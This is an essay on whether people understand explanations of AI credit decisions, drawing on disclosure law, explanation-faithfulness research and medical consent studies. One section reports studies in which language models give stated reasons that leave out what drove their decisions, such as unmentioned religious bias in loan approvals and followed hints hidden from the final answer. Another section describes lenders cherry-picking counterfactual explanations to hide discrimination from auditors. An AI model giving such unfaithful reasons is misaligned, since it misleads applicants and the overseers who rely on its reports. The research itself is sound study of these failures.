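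Comprehension standards can also affect the product, which some judges have seen as a reason to reject them. In 2000, a US appeals court considered whether a car lease was "clear" about the charge for ending it early, which depended on a complicated formula. The court ruled that a disclosure could be clear even if the average customer couldn't understand it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would in effect restrict which formulas a leasing company could use.

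Willis wants the law to do that. If a firm can't get its customers to understand a charge, it should have to simplify the charge or drop it. She cites two credit card company practices, one of which was charging interest retroactively after a late payment. The US Federal Reserve tried to write a disclosure that people could understand, found that no wording worked, and banned both practices. The invented lender might have the same problem with its cap on income points. If applicants kept failing the question however the lender worded the letter, it would have to consider whether the cap predicted repayment well enough to keep.

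## The view that explanations to lay people are the wrong safeguard

Willis offers her performance standards partly as an answer to critics who think the law should stop relying on disclosure. The best known are Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan. They object to mandated disclosure, meaning rules that make a firm or professional give people standard information to help them choose well. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American ...".

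### Why better drafting would not help

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed research on loan terms, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that disclosure generally fails. They think failure is inherent because disclosure depends on so many steps. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, and the firm must interpret the rule and assemble the information. The reader must then notice the document, read it, understand it and use it to choose better. If six such steps each had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only 26% of the time.

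Plainer wording can make a document easier to understand, but in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, the two professors add that it does nothing about the number of documents people receive. US officials designed a better mortgage form, and it did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower signing a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often more than 100 pages in all, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total. Each new disclosure duty takes up some of the attention that people could have given to the others. This objection applies more strongly to testing a form on volunteers than to Willis's audits, which test a firm's real customers, who have received all the documents.

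Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the pre-packaged information that people get before making a choice, and they don't claim that information never helps. A letter explaining why a loan applicant was refused comes after the decision, and the applicant has a strong reason to read it. Their evidence therefore counts more against a general notice about how a bank uses AI than against an explanation of the applicant's own case. Even for ordinary disclosures, The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

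### What would take the explanation's place

Ben-Shahar and Schneider propose no general replacement for disclosure. They argue that if it doesn't work, little is lost by dropping it, and lawmakers can then ask which problems need regulation and what kind. They also point out that in some markets intermediaries digest complex information for everyone else without needing disclosure rules. A website that compares interest rates may not need such rules, but no adviser can find out why a lender refused a particular applicant unless the lender gives its reasons.

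Łukasz Górski, in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, would replace the technical explanation with a justification like the one a court gives. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the steps that lead from them to her ruling, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the case. If she relied on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise show the applicant and its supervisors how the facts and the relevant legal and contractual rules support the refusal. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a bank can comply with the law by sending them and still leave the applicant with nothing she can use.

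Under this standard, the invented lender would have to defend its cap on income points, for example by showing that income above £60,000 no longer predicts repayment. It could provide a feature attribution or a counterfactual without doing so. The standard's weakness is that good reasons for a decision may not be the reasons that produced it. Górski accepts this gap in judges, who may act on intuition or bias and then cite the law. A lender whose model lowered an applicant's score because of her postcode could give an equally respectable justification based on her debts.

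Lawmakers can also restrict what the system does, which protects people who never read the explanation they are sent. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their finances, and to use no more of it than is necessary and proportionate. The AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, such as penalising people in one area of life for unrelated behaviour in another. Someone still has to check that lenders follow these rules.

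An auditor can do some of that checking, for instance by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. An expert reviewer, such as the one the Vienna court appointed in *Dun & Bradstreet*, examines a single person's case.

| Proposal | What replaces the explanation | What the invented lender's applicant would get |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping mandated disclosure | Nothing automatically | Perhaps only the refusal |
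| Justification | An argument that the refusal was lawful and reasonable | A defence of the 25-point penalty and the income cap |
| Substantive rules | Limits on data and uses | Protection from irrelevant inputs |
| Audits | Tests of the system on many cases | A system that a specialist has checked, but nothing about her own file |
| Expert review | A specialist who examines one case | A second opinion, probably only if she asks |

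### Understanding an explanation that is false

Another argument against relying on lay readers is that, even if they read everything, they can understand what they are told and still be wrong about the decision. CK's misleadingly good score in *Dun & Bradstreet* showed this. A comprehension test can't reveal the error if its right answers are taken from the same explanation.

A tester with access to the system could instead score readers' predictions against its real decisions. A false explanation would then lower their scores, but so would careless reading, and the tester couldn't tell from the scores alone which was the cause.

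A lender can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to print. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, and a "black box" that a second model approximates afterwards. If the lender uses a black box, someone has to check how well the second model approximates it.

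Even specialists don't agree on how to do that. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures of fidelity:

- Change the inputs and see whether the explanation correctly predicts how far the score moves.
- Keep only the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the result survives.
- Remove those inputs and see whether the result changes.

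They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They still consider fidelity a sensible requirement, but they think whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

### Two accurate explanations of one refusal

The same paper examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing US refusal notices. The method uses a version of SHAP to compare the applicant with an approved customer, then reports the weaknesses that contribute most to the difference in their scores.

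In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on file.

| Weakness | Share under SHAP | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
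| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, SHAP picks missed payments and inquiries. Ranking the weaknesses by how much correcting each one alone would achieve picks the other two. Both notices describe the model accurately but share no reasons. If the credit use figure is wrong, an applicant who gets the SHAP notice has no reason to check it.

The second ranking isn't always better. If a lender deducts points when *either* of two problems is present, correcting one achieves nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. US rules forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason but don't prescribe one method of finding it. (The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on AI in 2025, though the regulation and its official commentary still apply.)

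### How a firm can choose the explanation that suits it

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and she reapplies successfully two years later, but she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man.

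Bob claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so an auditor who could list the alternatives would catch him. But Bob could look at the list first and then choose between respectable rules. In a second example, one explanation changes the applicant's sex and income, and another changes her income, age and type of job. Bob could justify the first by counting changes, or the second by measuring distance on a standard scale, where it is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044).

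The researchers also tried this on real census data, using a common program for generating counterfactuals. Their cheating provider avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to choose the closest alternative, an auditor could catch him within ten cases. When he claimed instead to minimise the number of changes, the first ten cases showed no sign of cheating, and only 8 of the first 100 did. This auditor had the provider's code and settings, whereas a refused applicant has only one letter.

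Random variation makes detection even harder, because the program can give a different explanation each time it runs. A provider can run it repeatedly and keep the explanation they prefer, and an auditor who reproduces that explanation learns only that the program can produce it. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to fix the procedure in advance, including how to measure distance and which random settings to use. Such a rule makes sense only if lenders continue to explain their decisions.

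### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write out reasons for its decision, but those reasons are more text from the same system and may leave out what actually led to the decision. A second model may therefore still be needed to explain it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, changing one detail of the applications at a time. Across 2,500 applications, one model approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, only about 12% of the model's responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant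 and as acceptable for the other.

Other researchers plant a hint in a quiz question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that 12 openly available models mentioned the hint between 40% and 90% of the time. They were much more likely to do so in their working than in the final answer, which is the part a customer would normally see. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes this method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, where no hint was planted.

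The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. The observers were other AI models, and the score was

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

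Yet 5–15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a model let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations that help on average are useful to a developer who reads thousands of them, but an applicant gets only one and can't tell whether it is misleading.

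Bigger models may not solve this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the changes a model proposed reversed its decision 12 points more often with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models.

### Mistakes that only the applicant can see

There is a good case for having specialists check both systems and explanations, but that doesn't mean they can replace the applicant as a reader. Suppose one credit file in a thousand wrongly lists a stranger's debt. Approval rates for men and women would hardly change, so an auditor who compares averages would see nothing wrong. Rerunning an affected application would produce the same refusal, because the system is working as designed, so only the applicant is likely to notice the error.

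April may also notice when a stated reason is false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small language models answer quiz questions by choosing among short profiles and state what a rejected profile lacked. The models mostly had access to nothing but the profiles. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. If an employer told April that it had rejected her for lacking a degree that was on her CV, she would spot the mistake immediately.

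A critic could answer that people need only their data for this, not an explanation. The data is enough when the file is short. But the fraud detector described earlier uses 87 inputs, and someone who finds three small errors among them needs to know whether any of them affected the decision. A badly chosen reason can also lead them to overlook the entry that did, as the refusal notice based on SHAP showed.

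### Why contesting a decision takes reasons

To contest a decision, a person needs a specific point to dispute. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that after-the-fact explanations can't provide one, because someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. This objection is fair when a borrower disputes how the system weighs her debts, but it matters much less when she disputes the facts. Once the lender admits it counted a debt, she can prove the debt isn't hers, even if the lender estimated its effect only roughly. Górski also says consumers need arguments to challenge a decision, so under his proposal they would still have to read the reasons for it.

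Requiring lenders to give reasons may help even applicants who never read them. Shanklin and colleagues note that US lawmakers introduced refusal notices partly because they thought lenders who must explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. If the lawmakers were right, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are wrong that little would be lost by dropping such notices. But the deterrent is weak if a lender can substitute a harmless reason, as Bob did. Only someone who compares the letters with the system is likely to discover the substitution.

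## Does giving information produce understanding? Evidence from medicine

The judges in *Canterbury v. Spence* thought that all but exceptional patients could follow a plain explanation at least roughly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect much less of readers and count medical consent among the failures of disclosure. Since at least 1969, researchers have been testing what people understand of the studies they agree to join, so there is plenty of evidence on which view is more accurate.

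Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. An ethics committee checks the consent form, and staff are supposed to discuss it with each volunteer before she signs, so disclosure ought to be at its best in trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, suspect that patients in ordinary care understand even less than trial volunteers do.

### What people understand of the trials they join

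*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants. When the patients were children, the studies mostly looked at their parents instead. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies, using stricter criteria. They excluded interviews, studies that asked people only whether they felt informed, and studies that didn't publish their questions.

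Two ideas in the table are specific to trials. Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment with no active ingredient.

| What people had to understand | Pooled share who did, with 95% confidence interval (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest and highest results (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 76% (71–80%) | 63% and 100% |
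| Taking part is voluntary | 75% (68–81%) | 54% and 96% |
| Risks and side effects | 67% (57–75%) | 7% and 100% |
| Placebo | 53% (38–68%) | 13% and 87% |
| Randomisation | 52% (41–63%) | 10% and 96% |

The judges were too optimistic. About three-quarters of participants knew they could leave the trial, but only about half understood that chance would decide their treatment. More than a third didn't realise that the treatment might not help them. Only 55% could name a single risk, and asking people to name one is a better test than asking whether they knew there were risks.

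But most people understood most of the items, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view looks too bleak. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska also overstate the problem. In most of the studies they list, about half or more of the participants understood randomisation, not the "small minority" they describe.

The ranges are so wide partly because the tests differed. The 96% for randomisation came from one group of candidates for an HIV vaccine trial, who answered true/false questions before they had signed the consent form. The 10% came from arthritis patients in Argentina. In another study, some participants answered up to five years after giving consent. People who guess on a true/false question are right half the time, so a score of 75% may mean that only half knew the answer.

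Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on several topics, including the purpose of the trial and the right to withdraw, when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The researchers think these lower scores are probably closer to the truth, because people can choose an answer from a list without understanding it. But open questions can underestimate understanding, because some people understand more than they can put into words.

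Readers are also less likely to get every item right than to get any single item right. In *Subjects Agree to Participate in Environmental Health Studies*, Lee, Lampert and colleagues (2011) tested 73 people who had just signed a consent form of 1,000 to 1,300 words, written below an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Only three had a perfect score, and 53% were unaware of two or more risks. They did poorly even though most worked for a large US public health agency and many wrote or reviewed consent forms or study plans at work. They spent an average of two minutes on a text that takes at least four to read. The risks were minor, such as temporarily discoloured urine, so the participants may not have cared about them.

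Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding of any item over 30 years, despite many attempts to improve consent forms. They suggest that understanding may have reached its limit, that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that there may have been too little data to show a gain. Later experiments with better forms are evidence against such a limit.

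### How researchers measure health literacy

Understanding also depends on the reader. In the pooled studies, people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation, placebo and their right to withdraw. But education only roughly indicates how well someone can use a document, so researchers also measure health literacy, which is the ability to obtain, understand and use health information.

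One test, the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), uses word recognition. The patient reads 66 medical words aloud, from "fat" and "flu" to harder ones such as "osteoporosis", and the tester counts how many are pronounced correctly. The test takes a few minutes and embarrasses people less than an exam. But someone can pronounce "osteoporosis" without knowing what it is, and the test involves no numbers.

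The Newest Vital Sign uses the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream. The patient keeps the label in front of her while she answers six questions. To work out how many calories the whole tub contains, for example, she has to find the calories per serving and multiply by the number of servings. This is closer to reading a credit score, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether she had trouble with the reading or the arithmetic. The test also doesn't measure whether she can follow a conversation or would know whom to ask for help.

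Literacy tests may not identify the people who need a clearer text. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients got either standard labels or simplified ones, such as "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". Patients who said they found instructions hard to understand did better with the simplified labels, but those with low scores on the literacy measures did not. With so few patients this could be chance, but asking people whether they find instructions hard to understand may be a useful addition to testing them.

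Population surveys show how common low health literacy is, but they measure it differently. A 2003 US government survey gave adults tasks using health documents, and 36% performed at the lower two of four levels. A 2011 European survey asked people how easy or difficult they found tasks such as understanding a leaflet, and classed 47% as having limited health literacy. Because the European figure is self-reported, it counts people who misread leaflets without noticing as having no difficulty. Neither a doctor nor a lender can use these surveys to determine how well a particular person understands information.

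### When someone explains it aloud

Giving information aloud might help people who read poorly. In *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information* (Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues, 2015), 334 adults watched a 50-second video, in English or Spanish, in which a woman invited them to join a trial of an invented cholesterol drug. She covered the reason for the invitation, the side effects, the alternatives and the right to refuse. The participants then answered six questions and got 3.7 right on average.

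Most participants understood the word "voluntary" (96% of English speakers and 85% of Spanish speakers), but only 17% and 10%, respectively, chose the probability that matched a "rare" side effect. A lender that writes that it "rarely" reverses a refusal on appeal should expect similar confusion.

Age, sex, race, language and education together explained 15% of the variation in scores. Adding general cognitive ability raised this to 17%, and adding health literacy raised it to 29%. Once the researchers accounted for health literacy, race and language no longer predicted who understood. Skill with numbers was the clearest predictor among the health literacy measures, even though the information was spoken.

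Some of this link may come from the method, because the health literacy test was also given on a computer and included questions about videos. And 71% of the variation remained unexplained. Still, the study gives little reason to think that a lender could solve the problem by reading its refusal letter over the phone.

### Repeating an instruction and following it

The best-known evidence that people can be given instructions without understanding them comes from prescription labels. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Terry Davis and colleagues interviewed 395 patients at three US clinics that mainly served poor people. They showed each patient five labelled medicine bottles and asked how the patient would take each medicine. They also measured literacy with the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM).

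Overall, 46% of the patients misunderstood at least one label. The share was 63% among those who read at or below a sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12), but it was nearly 38% even among patients with adequate literacy, according to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that 374 of the 1,975 answers were wrong. Most of these got the dose or frequency wrong, and only 9% came from people who couldn't find the instructions or said they were unable to read.

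One of the labels read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". The researchers asked patients who had stated this correctly to count out the pills for one day. Among the patients with the lowest literacy, 71% could state the instruction but only 35% could count out four pills, so about half of those who could state it could not carry it out. According to MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Drug Label Comprehension*, 63% of the middle group and only 80% of the most literate patients counted correctly.

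The usual mistake was to take two pills a day. In Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006), Michael Wolf, who led the study with Davis, blames the wording more than the arithmetic. "Twice daily" leaves patients to work out when to take the pills and how many to take each day. Davis wanted labels to give the time of day.

Recall questions can make readers look much better informed than they are, so a test of whether readers can use an explanation needs questions that require them to apply it. Asking the invented lender's applicant how many points she lost for her collection account only tests recall, like asking a patient to repeat the label. A better question is whether she would get the loan on £80,000 a year with the same account on file, which is like asking the patient to count out the pills.

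The study also shows that such tests can be hard to mark. Three doctors, who didn't know the patients' literacy levels, rated the spoken answers and disagreed on 147 of them, which five more experts settled by majority vote. Raters would have no reason to disagree about whether a patient counted out the right number of pills or a reader correctly predicted a lender's yes or no.

### Feeling informed

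In the study of Argentine arthritis patients, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed a high level when the researchers tested them.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, found a milder mismatch in Romania. They gave 275 adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and asked eight multiple-choice questions. Participants scored 6.81 out of 8 on average (85%), with correct answers ranging from 95% on the easiest question to 65% on the hardest. They rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5.

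The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rank people identically. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a particular person understood. The researchers take the correlation as a sign that patients overestimate what they know, but their figures don't show that, since people rated themselves highly and also scored highly. Nearly 71% of the participants had a university degree, nobody was ill, and the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the average score is probably higher than it would be among hospital patients.

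As with the two versions of the medicine leaflet, ratings can fail to reflect a real difference between documents. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) gave each participant one of three forms. Average scores ranged from 66% to 79% depending on the form, but 93% to 96% of each group felt well informed.

### Shorter and simpler forms

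The longest of the three forms came from a Bristol Myers Squibb trial of a drug to prevent strokes. The researchers cut it from 21 pages to 14, using shorter sentences, everyday words, tables of risks and a timeline of visits. They also made a three-page version based on an FDA template. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to the three forms and asked them 14 questions, without letting them look back at the form.

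| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 66% | 79% | 69% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31% | 68% | 57% |
| Understood randomisation | 57% | 74% | 71% |

The middle form did best overall. The shortest was just as easy to read, but its average score was not statistically significantly higher than the original's. It probably left out too much that people needed. A lender should therefore be wary of cutting its explanation to one sentence.

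The experiment has important limits. The participants weren't patients, and nobody discussed the form with them, as staff would in a real trial. The researchers also note that the 14-page form did not improve understanding among participants from ethnic minorities or with less education, the groups they most hoped to help.

Real trials have shown smaller gains. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* covered more than 4,000 people joining a study called START, with some sites using the shorter form and others the standard one. The typical comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with both forms, and about four in five people understood randomisation whichever form they got. Conversations with staff may have made up for the worse form.

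*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised experiments. It expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary, so that results from tests with different scales could be combined. If the gain were 0.5 standard deviations, the average person who got the improved consent process would score higher than about 69% of those who didn't.

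| Type of change | Pooled effect, in standard deviations | Experiments that found a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified or redesigned form | 1.73 | 9 of 22 |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 or 1.03 | 3 of 6 |
| Video or computer presentation | 0.30 (could be chance) | 5 of 16 |
| Quiz with feedback | Not pooled | 1 of 3 |

The figure of 1.73 is hard to believe. It would mean that the average reader of a simplified form did better than 96% of those who read the standard form, yet more than half of the experiments showed no clear gain. Across the 21 comparisons for which the review lists both scores, the median gain was 3 percentage points. The pooled effect was 2.23 in simulated trials but only 0.57 in real ones, and the 0.57 could be due to chance. Simplifying a form is worth doing because it costs little and rarely does harm, but on its own it is unlikely to make a confusing decision clear.

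Translation may help more, at least for people who struggle with the language. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a simulated consent exercise for cancer treatment with 91 people who had limited English. The most important fact in the consent form was that the treatment would not cure the disease. With a bilingual form, 60% understood this, compared with 35% of those who got the form only in English. Even with the bilingual form, two in five people did not understand it.

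### Conversation and teach-back

Nishimura and colleagues think nothing yet replaces a good conversation. The size of the benefit from longer discussions is uncertain, because their summary gives the effect as 0.53 and their main text as 1.03, and only four experiments went into the estimate. Even the lower figure would be useful. In one of the studies they reviewed, patients who got an extra phone call from a cancer nurse scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for patients who didn't. *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent* cites a survey in which one in seven trial participants said that nobody from the research team had gone through the consent form with them.

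But a conversation doesn't show whether the listener has understood unless someone checks. In teach-back, the patient repeats the information in her own words and the doctor explains again whatever she missed. Some researchers repeat this until she gets everything right, which they call teach-to-goal. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* describes one version, in which staff read out a consent form written at a fifth-grade level, answer questions and then test the patient. If she makes a mistake, they explain again and retest her.

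Rebecca Sudore and colleagues tried this approach with 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy, and reported the results in 2006. Only 28% answered every question correctly after the first explanation, but 80% had done so after the second and 98% by the end. People with lower literacy needed more rounds. The study had no comparison group, but an older randomised experiment in Nishimura and colleagues' review also suggests that repetition helps. Elderly volunteers who could repeat a quiz up to three times averaged 89%, compared with 69% for those who took it once.

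These results are the best in the field, and they suggest that most people who fail to understand a consent form can understand its contents with help. But someone who hears the same question three times may learn only the answer. Wolf had this worry about teach-back after the label study, because patients could repeat instructions they would have followed wrongly. Doctors could guard against this by asking patients to count out the pills, or by changing the question each time.

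Some people fail even with teach-to-goal, and studies differ in how they handle this. In the PREPARE study, a patient who fails three times can't take part. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* also uses the method, but allows a relative or other representative to give consent.

### Consent forms rewritten by language models

Language models can now rewrite a consent form in seconds, but few researchers seem to have tested whether readers understand the result. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) set out to judge how readable, understandable and actionable forms written by the model Mistral 8x22B were. Assessors can rate these qualities from the text alone, without testing whether patients understand it.

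*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said they understood better after reading a summary, but this is only self-reported understanding. GPT-4 also made mistakes when it added details that weren't in the original forms.

The same model wrote multiple-choice questions about the forms, and more than 85% of these agreed with human annotations. Generating questions this way could make comprehension tests much cheaper. It could also let a firm write a new question for every retest, provided someone checks the questions.

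### From consent forms to refusal letters

The medical evidence shows that people can receive clear information and sign for it without understanding it. A signed consent form is not good evidence of understanding, and a lender's record that an applicant opened her refusal letter is even weaker evidence.

People probably make the same kinds of mistakes with explanations of credit decisions. In medicine, they understood the right to withdraw well, which is what they would expect, and randomisation badly, which contradicts the normal expectation that a doctor chooses the best treatment for each patient. The invented lender's cap on income points also contradicts expectations. Most people expect a higher income to help, so the applicant may well miss the sentence explaining that it can't get her the loan. People also have trouble with numbers in medicine, and a credit decision consists almost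 entirely of numbers.

These percentages don't apply directly to refused applicants. Most of the studies tested people's memory, sometimes months later, but an applicant can reread her letter while writing her complaint. Only one study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review let patients consult the form. In that study, 97% of those who found the right passage understood the benefits of the trial, compared with about 35% of those who didn't find it. A short letter with clear headings might therefore be understood better than a consent form. However, trial volunteers can usually ask questions of a doctor or nurse who wants them to take part, while a refused applicant may have nobody like that to ask.

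Teach-to-goal would be harder to transfer from medicine than plain language. A lender could offer to phone the applicant, ask what she would change, and correct her if she says "earn more". Doing this for every refusal would be expensive, but it would be reasonable for people who ask for a review. Unlike a trial, the lender couldn't exclude people who fail to give a correct answer, because nobody should lose the right to contest a decision that way. An adviser could act for them instead, much as a representative does for a patient.

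The biggest difference from medical consent is that an explanation of an AI decision may not accurately describe how the system made it, and neither plainer wording nor teach-back can correct that. Researchers can describe the procedure in a consent form exactly, including the odds of getting a placebo, because they designed it.

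## What lay and expert readers understand from AI explanations

Before requiring comprehension tests for explanations of AI decisions, regulators would need to know whether a test can measure what readers understand, and what happens when the explanation is partly wrong. People who would rather have specialists check the explanations assume that specialists understand them much better than lay people do.

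### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues gave 200 people explanations that were either fully correct or wrong by a set amount, then counted how often each person correctly predicted the system's decision. The participants, all graduates living in the UK or the US, looked at jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into class A and class B. The researchers added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to each curve, covering 15% of its length. The rest of the curve was random and had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

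The help was a coloured band over the stretch of the curve that decided its class, like the bands that feature attribution methods produce. It showed people where to look, but nobody told them the rule for deciding the class from that stretch. They practised on 20 curves, learning the answer after each guess, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know exactly what a correct explanation was. To make an explanation less correct, they slid the band sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Each participant saw only one level of correctness.

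| Correctness of the explanation | Average share of correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given explanations that were 70% correct did little better than guessing, and those given even less correct explanations scored about the same. The results don't show whether 85% correct is good enough. People in that group scored 6.6 points lower than those with perfect explanations, but the true difference could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a small gain. This uncertainty matters because the researchers think real explanation methods may well differ from one another by about this much.

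Some participants worked out how to use the explanation and others didn't, a split that the averages don't show. With perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Many of the others scored near 10. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanation therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to use it.

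Fidelity alone was not enough, since more than half of a group of graduates fell short of 16 even with a perfect explanation. The task was deliberately abstract so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, whereas a loan applicant knows what income is. But most real systems follow rules far more complicated than "peak or valley".

Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the band without knowing why it worked, or they may have been unable to put the rule into words. With the pill labels, by contrast, many patients could repeat the instruction but not follow it.

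People can predict many decisions correctly from a mistaken rule. Suppose an applicant believes that the invented lender refuses everyone who has a debt collection account. She would correctly predict that it refuses someone with £80,000 a year, one collection account and 30% of their credit in use. Her prediction would be wrong only if that person used 10% of their credit, because they would then score 53 points and get the loan. A good test therefore needs cases in which the most likely misunderstandings lead to the wrong answer.

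Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for the test. In the group with perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the worst explanations, 37% agreed, although only 2 of 48 could describe the rule. Even with perfect explanations, ratings were related to accuracy mainly among participants who predicted well, and were almost unrelated to it among those who scored below 16.

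### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also understand everything in a correct explanation and then assume something that isn't in it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this on 200 people in the UK in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The study used an imaginary home health system that rated someone's risk of a chronic disease as high or low, based on measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough to print, so the researchers could be sure every explanation was true.

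Each participant saw four explanations:

- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement
- a map of how the result would change with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For example, the bar chart showed that BMI mattered to the model but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk.

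On the settled statements, 85% of people answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the printed model. On the open statements, where the correct answer was that they couldn't tell, people did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% answered correctly. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct a third of the time. The map and the bar chart, which people found easiest to read, misled significantly more of them than the counterfactual did. People who got the open statements wrong also tended to be more confident than those who got them right, most clearly with the bar chart and the printed model.

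Some of these mistakes are understandable. A higher BMI does raise the risk of diabetes, so a participant who answered "true" may have been using common sense rather than misreading the chart. But common sense would also mislead the invented lender's applicant, who knows that a higher income usually helps.

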